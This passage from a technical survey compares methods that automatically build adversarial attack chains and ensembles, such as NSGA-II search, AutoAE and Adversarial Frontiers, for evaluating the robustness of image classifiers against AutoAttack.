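NSGA-II's usual rule for step 5 compares robust accuracy and the number of attack steps separately. Suppose chain P leaves 50% robust accuracy after 800 attack steps, Q leaves 52% after 100, and R leaves 52% after 800. P dominates R because it is stronger with the same number of steps, and Q dominates R because it is equally strong with fewer. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, because P is stronger but Q takes fewer steps. The algorithm keeps the undominated chains first, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on. If a group is too big for the remaining places, the algorithm keeps the chains farthest from their neighbours in accuracy and number of steps, which keeps the population varied.

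The whole search tries about 420 chains, or one in every 214,000 possible chains. The user must still set the chain length and decide how to weigh attack strength against computation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* makes this objection when proposing its greedy alternative.

### What the chains have in common

The best $\ell_\infty$ chain runs MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25, and PGD on the margin loss for 125. With nine targets, this costs $9 \times 50 + 9 \times 25 + 125 = 800$ gradient evaluations per image. Mao and colleagues found it on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, and repeated the search on other networks and data sets:

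| Model attacked | First attack | Second attack | Third attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted | PGD, margin |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted | PGD, margin |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted | PGD, CE |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted | PGD, CE |
| ResNet-50, SVHN (house numbers) | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted | PGD, margin |
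| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted | Momentum, CE |
| ResNet-50, MNIST | MultiTargeted | SPSA | MultiTargeted |
| ImageNet model | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted | PGD, CE |

Mao and colleagues' best chain mixes targeted and untargeted margins. They present its final margin attack as a complement to attacks that use cross-entropy, but no attack in the chain uses cross-entropy, because they define MultiTargeted with margins too.

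Four of the other chains do mix the two kinds of loss, but they put cross-entropy last. That was the weaker order in Antoniou and colleagues' experiments, probably because a late cross-entropy stage can undo a successful attack. That can't happen here, because Mao and colleagues save the perturbed image after every attack and count the original as broken if any saved version fools the model. Their method is therefore both a chain and an ensemble, and some of its gain comes from ensembling.

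Longer chains seem to add little. The best chain of length five ends with 25 steps of PGD limited to 2/255 and a single step limited to 1/255.

### How the chain compares with AutoAttack

Mao and colleagues ran the ResNet-50 chain unchanged on seven CIFAR-10 defences, and also searched for a new chain on each. They searched for the best single attack (MultiTargeted with 100 steps) and the best ensemble (MultiTargeted, PGD on cross-entropy and PGD on the margin loss) as well:

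| Robust accuracy (%) by model | Best single attack | Best ensemble | AutoAttack | ResNet-50 chain | New chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 50.12 | 49.58 | 49.25 | 49.18 | 49.18 |
| TRADES | 52.01 | 51.51 | 51.28 | 51.19 | 51.10 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) | 55.23 | 55.02 | 54.92 | 54.82 | 54.69 |
| Ding and colleagues (2019) | 41.85 | 41.56 | 41.44 | 40.87 | 40.69 |
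| Grathwohl and colleagues (2019) | 9.12 | 8.33 | 8.15 | 7.47 | 7.28 |
| Mustafa and colleagues (2019) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 60.74 | 60.12 | 59.53 | 59.45 | 59.38 |

The chain beat AutoAttack on all seven models, though by 0.10 points or less on four of them. Mao and colleagues also call it six times faster, because they count 4,850 gradient evaluations for AutoAttack against 800 for the chain. But the published AutoAttack needs at most 1,900 gradient steps, about 2.4 times as many as the chain, and most of its other computation is Square's forward passes, which take less compute than gradient steps.

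The reported gains are larger on ImageNet. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the CIFAR-10 chain lowered robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 40.03% to 38.30% on an adversarially trained model, and from 21.54% to 19.41% on a model that filters noise out of its internal features. A new search lowered accuracy by at most another 0.14 points.

The evaluation used 1,000 images, so every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.1%, but most of these figures are not. Some may be averages or come from a different set of images. If the two attacks ran on different samples of 1,000 images, chance alone could produce a gap of two points.

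An outside test on CIFAR-10 was less favourable. *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* ran the published $\ell_\infty$ chain on 500 images from each of six models. Robust accuracy under the chain was 0.2 to 1.0 points higher than in the same paper's AutoAttack results on five models, and 2.2 points lower on the sixth. These results make the chain's small lead on CIFAR-10 doubtful, but they don't show that AutoAttack is better, because the five differences in AutoAttack's favour amount to only one to five images each.

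### Does the order of starting points matter?

The chain beat Mao and colleagues' searched ensemble by 0.20 to 0.86 points when both used 800 gradient evaluations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chaining, since the chain contains two MultiTargeted attacks and the ensemble only one.

The memetic-algorithm paper made the cleaner comparison, keeping the attacks fixed and changing only whether each one started from the original image or from the output of an earlier attack. Three attacks can be connected in six ways. On one CIFAR-100 model, robust accuracy was 27.0% under five of these and 26.8% under the sixth, a difference of one image in 500. The pure chain, in which each attack starts from the previous one's output, took 258 seconds. The pure ensemble, in which every attack starts from the original image, took 303 seconds.

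Four attacks on a CIFAR-10 model were combined in 24 ways. Robust accuracy ranged from 3.0% to 5.0%, and was 3.6% for both the pure chain and the pure ensemble. The chain took 372 seconds, compared with 711 for the ensemble. Some mixed arrangements may really be better than either, but the lowest robust accuracy among 24 results on 500 images will look good partly by luck.

On these two models, the benefit of chaining was speed. This is probably because a later attack succeeds sooner when it starts from an already altered image, which leaves fewer images for the attacks that follow.

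### How much does the search algorithm matter?

Mao and colleagues compared four ways of searching, judged by robust accuracy on the ResNet-50 model:

| Search method | Robust accuracy (%) | Search time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 100 random chains | 52.09 | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44 | 5 GPU days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02 | 5 GPU days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18 | 3 GPU days |

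Reinforcement learning here trains a small network to propose chains and rewards it for strong ones. Bayesian optimisation fits a model to predict how well untried chains would do, then uses the predictions to choose which one to test next.

NSGA-II did best, but its comparison with random search is uneven because it had about nine times as long to search. Comparing the search methods with MultiTargeted alone, which left 50.12%, is more revealing. Random search and reinforcement learning both did worse than MultiTargeted, even though it was among their options, and Bayesian optimisation beat it by only 0.10 points.

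The design of the search space probably explains much of this. In the eight chains above, 20 of the 24 attacks use full magnitude, but the search has to find that setting separately for each position. Only about 5% of random chains of length three contain MultiTargeted at full magnitude. The memetic algorithm, which combines NSGA-II with a local search that changes one setting at a time, starts every attack at full magnitude. It also tests early candidates on only 36 images, spread evenly from the lowest to the highest cross-entropy. In a check with 20 random attacks, the ranking on these images was almost the same as on the full set.

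These changes cut the search to three GPU days, compared with 20 for a reimplementation of Mao and colleagues' method. Mao and colleagues had not released their search code, and had estimated that their search took three GPU days. The reimplemented search was also unreliable. On the Zhang and Xu model, the chain it found reduced robust accuracy only to 44.0%, while the chain that Mao and colleagues had published for a different model reduced it to 36.4%.

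### Do chains transfer?

An evaluator can avoid most of the search computation by reusing a chain. Mao and colleagues ran the ResNet-50 chain on three other CIFAR-10 networks and on models for SVHN, MNIST and CIFAR-100. On all six, it reduced robust accuracy to 0.19 to 0.45 points below AutoAttack's result, and a new search for each model lowered it by at most another 0.17 points. On DenseNet, the new search returned the same chain. All six models used standard adversarial training, though, and Mao and colleagues warn that a chain may not transfer to a different kind of defence.

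They also searched for chains whose altered images would fool a second network that the attacker cannot inspect. The best chains were quite different. All six start with a single FGSM step of 2/255 or 3/255 and contain at least one momentum attack, and none uses MultiTargeted. These chains beat the searched ensemble in five of six tests, by 0.08 to 0.60 points. Strong attacks often exploit details of the network they run on, so the best attack for measuring one model's robustness can be poor at fooling another.

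### Searching the loss as well

In Mao and colleagues' search space, choosing an attack also fixes its loss. *A^3D* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) makes the loss a separate choice. Its platform offers seven losses, which are cross-entropy plus logit and probability versions of the margin loss, DLR and minus the true-class score. Combining these with attack type, magnitude and number of steps gives up to 12 billion chains of length three. Sun and colleagues also list restarts among the choices, but their formulas and printed chains include no restart setting.

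They compared algorithms that minimise robust accuracy alone with NSGA-II, which also minimises running time. Each searched on one adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Sun and colleagues then tested the resulting chain on other CIFAR-10 models, with 500 images each. Differential evolution, which makes new candidates by mixing existing ones and keeps those that improve, found the strongest chain:

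| Robust accuracy (%) by model | 50 steps of PGD, margin | Random search | NSGA-II | Particle swarm | Differential evolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 53.4 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| TRADES | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.2 | 52.6 | 51.6 |
| Zhang and Wang (2019) | 50.6 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 49.6 | 38.4 |
| Zhang and Xu | 62.0 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 63.0 | 36.6 |

Three of the four searched chains did worse on the Zhang and Xu model than plain PGD with the margin loss, so a chain that does well on the model used for the search can do poorly on another. Of the four chains, NSGA-II's ran fastest, but its search took 0.97 GPU days, compared with 0.15 for differential evolution. Mao and colleagues' ranking of search algorithms therefore doesn't hold in general.

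NSGA-II's chain doesn't contain MultiTargeted, but the chains from particle swarm and differential evolution do. Those two chains differ by 26 points on the Zhang and Xu model. The particle swarm chain uses MultiTargeted with the margin loss, while the differential evolution chain uses it mainly with cross-entropy. In the later memetic search, seven of the eight $\ell_\infty$ chains for CIFAR-10 also use MultiTargeted with cross-entropy. These results hint that cross-entropy may be the better loss for targeted runs on some models, but Sun and colleagues did not vary the loss alone. The two chains in A^3D also differ in magnitude and number of steps.

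The platform also uses searched attacks to help design networks. Sun and colleagues picked one architecture for its accuracy under FGSM and another for its accuracy under a searched attack. Under a searched attack, the first had 41.6% robust accuracy and the second 49.4%, but the second was less accurate on clean images (83.00% versus 88.57%). Both architectures came from random searches, so luck may account for part of the difference.

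### Choosing the attack for each image

The searches above find a single chain and apply it to every image. *A^2* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) instead trains an attacker that chooses each step separately for each image. The attacker is designed for adversarial training, which alternates between attacking the training images and updating the model to classify them correctly. A slow search would be useless there because the model changes with every update.

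At each step the attacker picks one of seven operations: follow the gradient or its sign, do either with momentum, add Gaussian or uniform noise, or do nothing. Ten steps allow $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, sequences. The attacker scores each operation $o$ by

$$e_o = (\nabla_x \ell \, W_q)^\top W_o,$$

where $\nabla_x \ell$ is the loss gradient for this image, $W_q$ is a learned matrix that compresses it into a short vector, and $W_o$ is a learned vector for the operation. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, from which the attacker draws one operation. It sets the step size in a similar way, but as a weighted average of five sizes.

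A random draw has no useful gradient, so Xu and colleagues add random noise to the scores and apply a softmax sharp enough to put nearly all the weight on one operation. The result behaves almost like a random draw but is differentiable. After each update of the model, one gradient step adjusts the attacker to raise the model's loss.

The stronger training attacks produced more robust models. Under AutoAttack, which was not used in training, robust accuracy rose from 47.04% to 48.36% with standard adversarial training and from 53.08% to 55.03% with TRADES. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.76 points with standard adversarial training, which may explain some of the robustness gain, but rose by 0.89 points with TRADES. In one comparison, the learned attacker raised training time from 920 to 970 seconds per pass through the data.

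Xu and colleagues also tested the attacker on four finished models. With 20 steps, it left robust accuracy 0.04 to 0.15 points lower than 100 steps of PGD did, and it took about 5% longer than 20 steps of PGD. The attacker learns its operations and step sizes but not its loss, and the results suggest that the loss matters more. At the same 20 steps, learning the operations and step sizes lowered robust accuracy by 0.17 to 0.52 points compared with PGD on cross-entropy. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss, with no learning, lowered it by 2.32 to 3.79 points. Xu and colleagues name the choice of loss as future work.

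## How is an attack ensemble built automatically for a fixed computing budget?

In an attack chain, each attack's result depends on the attack before it, so a search has to run every candidate chain. The attacks in an ensemble run separately, so an evaluator can run each one once, record which images it breaks, and then work out the result of any combination without using the model again. Deciding which attacks to run, and for how long, therefore takes little compute. AutoAE (2022) and the method in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) both decide this with a greedy rule. On models trained for the norm under test, robust accuracy under their ensembles is usually within a few tenths of a percentage point of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Frontiers* found larger gains on models tested under a different norm from the one used in training.

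### The greedy rule

Let $S_{a,t}$ be the set of images that attack $a$ breaks when it runs for $t$ steps. With a budget of $T$ steps per image, the evaluator wants the pairs $(a_1, t_1), \dots, (a_m, t_m)$ that solve

$$\max \; |S_{a_1,t_1} \cup \dots \cup S_{a_m,t_m}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_1 + \dots + t_m \le T.$$

This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The greedy rule builds the ensemble one pair at a time. If $U$ is the set of images that the ensemble already breaks, the rule adds the pair with the highest

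$$\frac{|S_{a,t} \setminus U|}{t},$$

which is the number of newly broken images per unit of cost.

Suppose the budget is 350 queries per image and the pool contains three attacks:

| Attack | Images broken | Queries | New images per query at the start | New images per query after C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 1 to 30 | 50 | 0.60 | – |
| A | 1 to 40 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 11 to 55 | 300 | 0.15 | 0.083 |

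The rule selects C first. C already breaks 30 of the 40 images that A breaks, so adding A would break 10 new images for 100 queries, while adding B would break 25 for 300. The rule therefore selects A, which leaves 200 queries, too few for B. The resulting ensemble breaks 40 images, whereas C and B together would have broken 55 and used exactly the 350 queries in the budget.

The greedy rule can do much worse than this. With a budget of 350 queries, if one attack breaks a single image with one query and another breaks 340 images with 350 queries, the rule picks the first attack and then has too few queries left for the second.

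The standard repair compares the greedy ensemble with the best single attack and keeps whichever breaks more images. In the example, it keeps B alone, which breaks 45. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*, work out the repair's worst-case performance. Its choice always breaks at least 42.9% as many images as the best possible ensemble if the greedy rule skips an attack that doesn't fit and keeps looking. The guarantee falls to 35.8% if the rule stops at the first attack that doesn't fit.

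A stronger repair tries adding the best single extra attack at every stage of the greedy run, which guarantees at least half of the best possible result. In the example, it would try B right after C and find the ensemble that breaks 55 images. The plain greedy rule also does well when every attack is short, achieving at least 59% of the best possible result if none uses more than a tenth of the budget.

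All these guarantees depend on diminishing returns, which means that an attack never adds more new images to a large ensemble than to a smaller one contained in it.

### AutoAE

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* applies the greedy rule almost unchanged. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, its method, AutoAE, chooses among five attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB, the CW attack and MultiTargeted. For $\ell_2$ it also has DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. Each attack has one restart and eight possible step counts, which range from 32 to 256 for APGD and from 125 to 1,000 for the CW attack. There are therefore 40 pairs of attack and step count under $\ell_\infty$ and 48 under $\ell_2$. The total budget is 1,000 steps.

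The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. Find the pair that breaks the most new images per step. In a tie, prefer the shorter run.
3. If that pair breaks nothing new or would exceed the budget, stop adding pairs. Otherwise add it and return to step 2.
4. Remove any run if the ensemble also contains a longer run of the same attack.

AutoAE therefore stops at the first pair that doesn't fit, and in the worked example it would also end with C and A. The last step is valid only if a longer run breaks every image that a shorter one does. This should usually be true, but APGD sets its checkpoints according to the length of the run, so a longer run can take a different path and fail on an image that the shorter run breaks.

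Each ensemble, one for $\ell_\infty$ and one for $\ell_2$, was built using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one adversarially trained model. Older models, ranked 49th and 14th on their respective RobustBench leaderboards, were chosen to test whether the ensembles would work on newer defences. The algorithm made seven picks for $\ell_\infty$ and five for $\ell_2$, which the final step reduced to four and three attacks. Both ensembles contain APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, and MultiTargeted, so the greedy rule kept several different losses. Building the ensembles took about half the GPU time of Mao and colleagues' genetic search.

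### What AutoAE guarantees

AutoAE comes with two theorems, and both guarantee less than they appear to. Under the first, the ensemble achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best success rate possible with the number of steps AutoAE actually spent, which can be far below the budget. In the worked example, the greedy rule spent 150 queries and broke 40 images, the most that any ensemble can break with 150 queries. The result is therefore optimal by this measure, even though 55 images could have been broken with 350 queries. The guarantee also applies only to the model and images used to build the ensemble.

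The second theorem concerns speed when the budget is unlimited. If the attacks run in the order AutoAE picked them, and each image drops out once an attack breaks it, the average number of steps needed to break an image is at most four times the smallest possible average. *Scenario Submodular Cover* (2016) states the general result behind this, which Streeter and Golovin proved for schedules that eventually cover everything. No ensemble breaks every image on a robust model, so the average is infinite for every ensemble. The bound is useful only if the evaluator leaves out the images that no attack in the pool can break.

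The worked example shows that speed and coverage can conflict. With an unlimited budget, the greedy order is C, A, B. It breaks 30 images after 50 queries, 10 more after 150 and another 15 after 450, an average of 177 queries per broken image. Running C and then B averages 186. The greedy order is the fastest, but it gives the wrong ensemble for a budget of 350 queries.

### AutoAE on RobustBench

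The main test used the two ensembles unchanged on 45 leading defences. AutoAE's robust accuracy was never higher than AutoAttack's:

| Test | Models | Lower than AutoAttack | Tied | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.01–0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0–3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.02–0.07 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.18–1.44 |

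AutoAE's figure was also lower on 29 of the models than the lowest on record in early 2022. Mao and colleagues' chains were each found by a search against a single defence. They were available for 13 of the models and did better than AutoAE on only one, by 0.02 points.

Most of the differences are tiny. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models under $\ell_\infty$, the median difference was about 0.05 points, or five images in 10,000. Under $\ell_2$, the 3.28-point difference comes from a single model, and no other exceeds 0.10. AutoAE's practical advantage is that it needs less computation, with at most 1,000 gradient steps per image compared with AutoAttack's 1,900 plus the queries for Square. But AutoAE has no counterpart to Square, so it's less safe for testing a defence that may mask its gradients.

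An ensemble built specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model left it with 46.3% robust accuracy, compared with 66.53% under the general $\ell_\infty$ ensemble. This specialized ensemble consists of MultiTargeted, APGD with cross-entropy, the CW attack and FAB, with 664 steps in all. If the 46.3% figure is correct, short runs of familiar attacks fooled the model on about 2,000 images where AutoAttack had failed. An error in the test, such as an attack exceeding the perturbation budget, seems more likely.

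The same paper suggests letting AutoAE delete or exchange attacks as well as add them. In the worked example, exchanging A for B would be enough to reach 55 images.

### Scoring an attack at every perturbation budget

AutoAE optimises for one value of $\epsilon$, and its result doesn't show how much lower the known attacks could push robust accuracy. *Adversarial Frontiers* addresses both problems with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model. If such an attack succeeds with a change of size $d$, the image counts as broken at every $\epsilon \ge d$. One run per image therefore gives the whole curve $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ of robust accuracy under attack $a$.

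The attack frontier is the curve obtained by taking, for each image, the smallest distance found by any attack in the pool. It shows the lowest robust accuracy that the pool can establish at each $\epsilon$, but a stronger attack from outside the pool could lower it.

The score for a single attack comes from Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that compares attacks instead of defences. *Adversarial Frontiers* calls it the Attack Optimality Index (AOI). Let $\epsilon_{\min}$ be the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The index compares areas under the curves up to that point:

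$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - \int_0^{\epsilon_{\min}} \rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - \int_0^{\epsilon_{\min}} \rho_{a^*}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon},$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the accuracy on unaltered images and $a^*$ stands for the frontier. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1, and one that breaks no image within $\epsilon_{\min}$ scores 0. Averaging over models gives the global index.

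As an example, take three images that the model classifies correctly, with distances in steps of 1/255:

| Smallest change found | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | AOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack P | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0.82 |
| Attack Q | 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.82 |
| Frontier | 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Here $\epsilon_{\min}$ is 8. The frontier is below that limit by $6 + 5 + 0 = 11$ steps in total and each attack is below it by 9, so each attack's ratio is $9/11$. Q would look better in an evaluation at 4/255 alone, because it breaks two images and P breaks one, but P would look better at 2/255.

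One weakness of the index is that a single very robust image can push every attack's score close to 1. If the third image needed a change of 80 instead of 8, P's score would rise from 0.82 to 0.99, although P would still miss the best result on image 2 by the same amount. A difference of half a percentage point in the results below may therefore be less trivial than it looks.

### The same attack in different libraries

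Cinà and colleagues used the index to compare 102 implementations of 20 attacks, drawn from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. They tested the implementations on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 queries per image. They report 815 experiments, but the runs they list add up to 650. For attacks like APGD that need a fixed $\epsilon$, they searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the attack succeeded.

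Only a few attacks came close to the frontier. On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$, targeted and untargeted APGD scored 97.6% and 97.5%, and the next best attack scored 94.6%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so a combination could do better than any single attack.

Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. In the $\ell_1$ tests, which limit the sum of all pixel changes, APGD's original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART's version scored lower because it runs five restarts by default instead of one, which used up the allowed queries before the search had tried small values of $\epsilon$. ART's version could still be strong at a single fixed $\epsilon$.

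On ImageNet, APGD's original code scored 36.2% under $\ell_2$ and 39.1% under $\ell_\infty$, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used DLR, but the loss probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The score is an average over four models, and failing completely on one would lower it by only 25 points, so the original code must have done badly on at least three. Yet when Guo and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy on five ImageNet models, average robust accuracy was only three points higher than with eight separate losses.

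Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors. For example, one library's version of the DeepFool attack crashes on certain labels, and another library's attack for changing as few pixels as possible can crash partway through a run. Some versions of FAB and the CW attack waste queries by computing two gradients separately when one would be enough. *Evaluating the Evaluators* advises evaluators to check an implementation before trusting it. This is especially important for an automatic method, because a faulty attack will look weak during construction and the greedy rule will leave it out.

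### Building an ensemble for the whole curve

AttackBench scores each attack alone and gives all of them the same number of queries. *Adversarial Frontiers* uses the index to divide one budget among attacks. Let $q_a$ be the number of queries that attack $a$ has so far, counting both forward and backward passes. At each step the method considers raising one attack to a larger number $\hat q$, and picks the change with the highest

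$$\frac{\overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\text{after}) - \overline{\mathrm{AOI}}(\text{before})}{\hat q - q_a},$$

where the bar means an average over the models used for construction. The rule differs from AutoAE's in two useful ways. Extending a run costs only the extra queries, whereas AutoAE pays for the longer run in full, and a change that doesn't fit the budget is skipped, so the process can continue with a smaller one. There is no guarantee for this version.

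The pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, though not all of them work under every norm. One of them, APGD$_{\min}$, is new. It adapts APGD by adjusting the perturbation budget separately for each image during the run. It starts from an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, shrinks the budget after each success and expands it after each failure. The pool includes it with the cross-entropy and DLR losses. Besides an ordinary run, each attack can have nine targeted runs, and most can have five restarts from random points. Every run can use up to 1,000 queries.

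Recording all these runs in advance takes far more computation than running the finished ensemble. Under $\ell_\infty$ there are four attacks, counting the two losses separately, with 15 runs each. On 17 models with 1,000 images each, these runs take about a billion queries. But the evaluator only has to record them once, and adding a new attack requires only that attack's runs.

The greedy process built the ensembles using 17 models, and 13 others were held out for testing. Of these 30 models, 20 were for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. For each norm, the process produced ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the previous one. The average index on the 13 held-out models was always within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the other 17. This is good evidence that the ensembles work on similar defences, but weaker evidence that they work on unfamiliar ones,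 because nine of the 13 held-out models come from the same paper or software library as a model used in construction.

### Which losses the ensembles kept

For APGD$_{\min}$, the greedy rule had a direct choice between cross-entropy and DLR, and it kept both under every norm and at every budget:

| Queries for APGD$_{\min}$ (CE / DLR) | 4,000 in total | 8,000 in total | 12,000 in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
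| $\ell_\infty$ | 800 / 2,400 | 2,800 / 4,200 | 3,200 / 4,300 |
| $\ell_2$ | 500 / 1,100 | 900 / 1,800 | 1,100 / 1,800 |
| $\ell_1$ | 1,900 / 1,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 | 5,000 / 4,000 |

DLR got more queries than cross-entropy under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, while cross-entropy got at least as many as DLR under $\ell_1$. An ensemble with only one of these losses would presumably have been worse for the same number of queries, since the greedy rule kept selecting both.

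Other attacks used the remaining queries. Under $\ell_2$, they used most of the 12,000, with PDGD (Primal-Dual Gradient Descent) alone using half of the total. The fourth set of ensembles is for the $\ell_0$ norm, which limits how many pixels may change. These ensembles don't include APGD$_{\min}$ because it has no $\ell_0$ version.

The $\ell_\infty$ ensembles also use at most 100 of their 12,000 queries on targeted runs. This is surprising, because targeted runs account for most of AutoAttack's strength. Part of the reason may be that the greedy rule scores each run separately. A run towards a single wrong class may break few new images per query, even if nine such runs together would break enough to justify their queries.

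### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

*Adversarial Frontiers* compares the ensembles with AutoAttack in two ways, over the whole curve and at the standard $\epsilon$ for each norm. On the 13 held-out models, the 12,000-query ensembles did as follows:

| Norm | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the standard ε | Average robust accuracy at the standard ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
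| $\ell_1$ | 13 models | 10 models | 0.6 points below AutoAttack's |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 models | 13 models | 1.5 points below |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 models | 5 models | 0.2 points above |

The comparison over the whole curve is slightly biased towards the ensembles. AutoAttack works at one $\epsilon$ at a time, so its curve consists of about ten values joined by straight lines. Where the true curve flattens as $\epsilon$ grows, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker. The comparison at the standard $\epsilon$ is biased towards AutoAttack, because the greedy rule did not optimise for that point.

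Under $\ell_\infty$ at the standard $\epsilon$, the ensemble ties with AutoAttack on four of the five models and beats it on the other by 0.2 points. Its worst result was on an ImageNet model, where it left 33.1% robust accuracy to AutoAttack's 32.2%. So for the most common kind of evaluation, the new ensemble is no improvement. It also uses more queries than AutoAttack, which needed between 192 and 6,691 per image on these models, though AutoAttack's queries produce only one point on the curve.

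The gains are much larger under $\ell_2$, with a drop from 20.3% to 15.5% on one ImageNet model, but none of the 13 held-out models was built to resist $\ell_2$ attacks. On the five construction models that were, the ensemble tied with AutoAttack four times and was 0.1 points worse once. AutoAE also tied with AutoAttack on most models from the $\ell_2$ leaderboard. The large gains therefore come from models attacked under a norm that their training did not cover, where AutoAttack seems to have more room for improvement.

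Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 helped most under $\ell_1$, where the average index on the held-out models rose from 97.83% to 98.94%. Under $\ell_\infty$ it rose only from 99.29% to 99.57%.

The nested budgets can also save queries. Suppose an evaluator has tested an established model with 12,000 queries and a new one with 4,000, and the new model's curve is already lower everywhere. Further queries can only lower it more, so the evaluator can reject the new model after a third of the queries. The comparison holds only for this ensemble, because another attack might lower the established model's curve as well.

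The full curves also show how much a ranking depends on $\epsilon$. Under $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as $\epsilon$ varied. To avoid picking one $\epsilon$, *Adversarial Frontiers* ranks models by the area under their curves, divided by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The ranking still depends heavily on the norm, and the CIFAR-10 model that ranks first under $\ell_\infty$ ranks between 13th and 16th under the other three.

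All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so the frontier can be far too high for a model that masks its gradients. An ensemble could then score close to 100% on the index and still greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

### Spending less on hopeless images

AutoAE and *Adversarial Frontiers* divide computation among attacks, while Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, divide it among images. Like AutoAttack, their method skips images that an earlier attack has broken. It also gives up on images that look unlikely to break and uses that computation on the rest.

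The method uses an image's margin loss to decide whether to keep attacking it. In tests on five models, the images that an attack would eventually break within 2,000 iterations tended to have a higher margin than the others, and the gap grew as the attack went on. Before each restart, the method therefore sorts the images by margin and drops those with the lowest values. It drops none at first, then 10% more at each restart until it reaches 90%, and finally 97%. The restarts also lengthen from 25 to 50 iterations. Dropped images count as robust, so the result remains a valid upper bound on robust accuracy.

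The method also learns where to start. Before each restart, it gives every class a weight and takes seven steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits. The weights are random in the first restart. Liu and colleagues found that, on a given model, the weights that led to successful attacks tended to have the same sign for the true class. On some models the successful starts raised the true-class logit, which they suggest may be due to gradient masking. Later restarts favour the sign that worked before. In one test, using the opposite sign weakened the attack on all 11 models, and on one of them robust accuracy was 55.47% instead of 40.01%.

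A comparison at 500 iterations per image separates the effects of these ideas:

| Robust accuracy (%) by defence | RLPE | Self-adaptive training | OAAT | Feature Scatter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, random starting noise | 60.65 | 54.29 | 51.50 | 52.98 |
| With random class weights | 59.74 | 53.49 | 51.13 | 38.56 |
| With learned class weights | 59.65 | 53.34 | 51.09 | 37.92 |
| With dropped images as well | 59.51 | 53.26 | 51.00 | 36.75 |

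All of these runs use the margin loss. Most of the improvement comes from starting with random class weights, an idea from earlier work. On the first three defences, learning the weights lowers robust accuracy by another 0.04 to 0.15 points, and dropping images by 0.08 to 0.14. On Feature Scatter, dropping images lowers it by 1.17 points.

The complete method reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 47 models tested, by about 0.1 points on average. It used about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and a fifth of its backward passes. On TRADES, it reduced robust accuracy to 53.01% with 178 backward passes per image. Sriramanan and colleagues' best combination used 2,000 gradient steps to reach the same figure.

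The method saves less computation on three models whose robustness ordinary PGD badly overestimates. On one of them, Feature Scatter, it used about 544 backward passes per image. The published schedule allows only about 250, so Liu and colleagues probably used a longer one for these models, although they say the settings were the same for every defence.

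## Can search tailor an attack to one defence?

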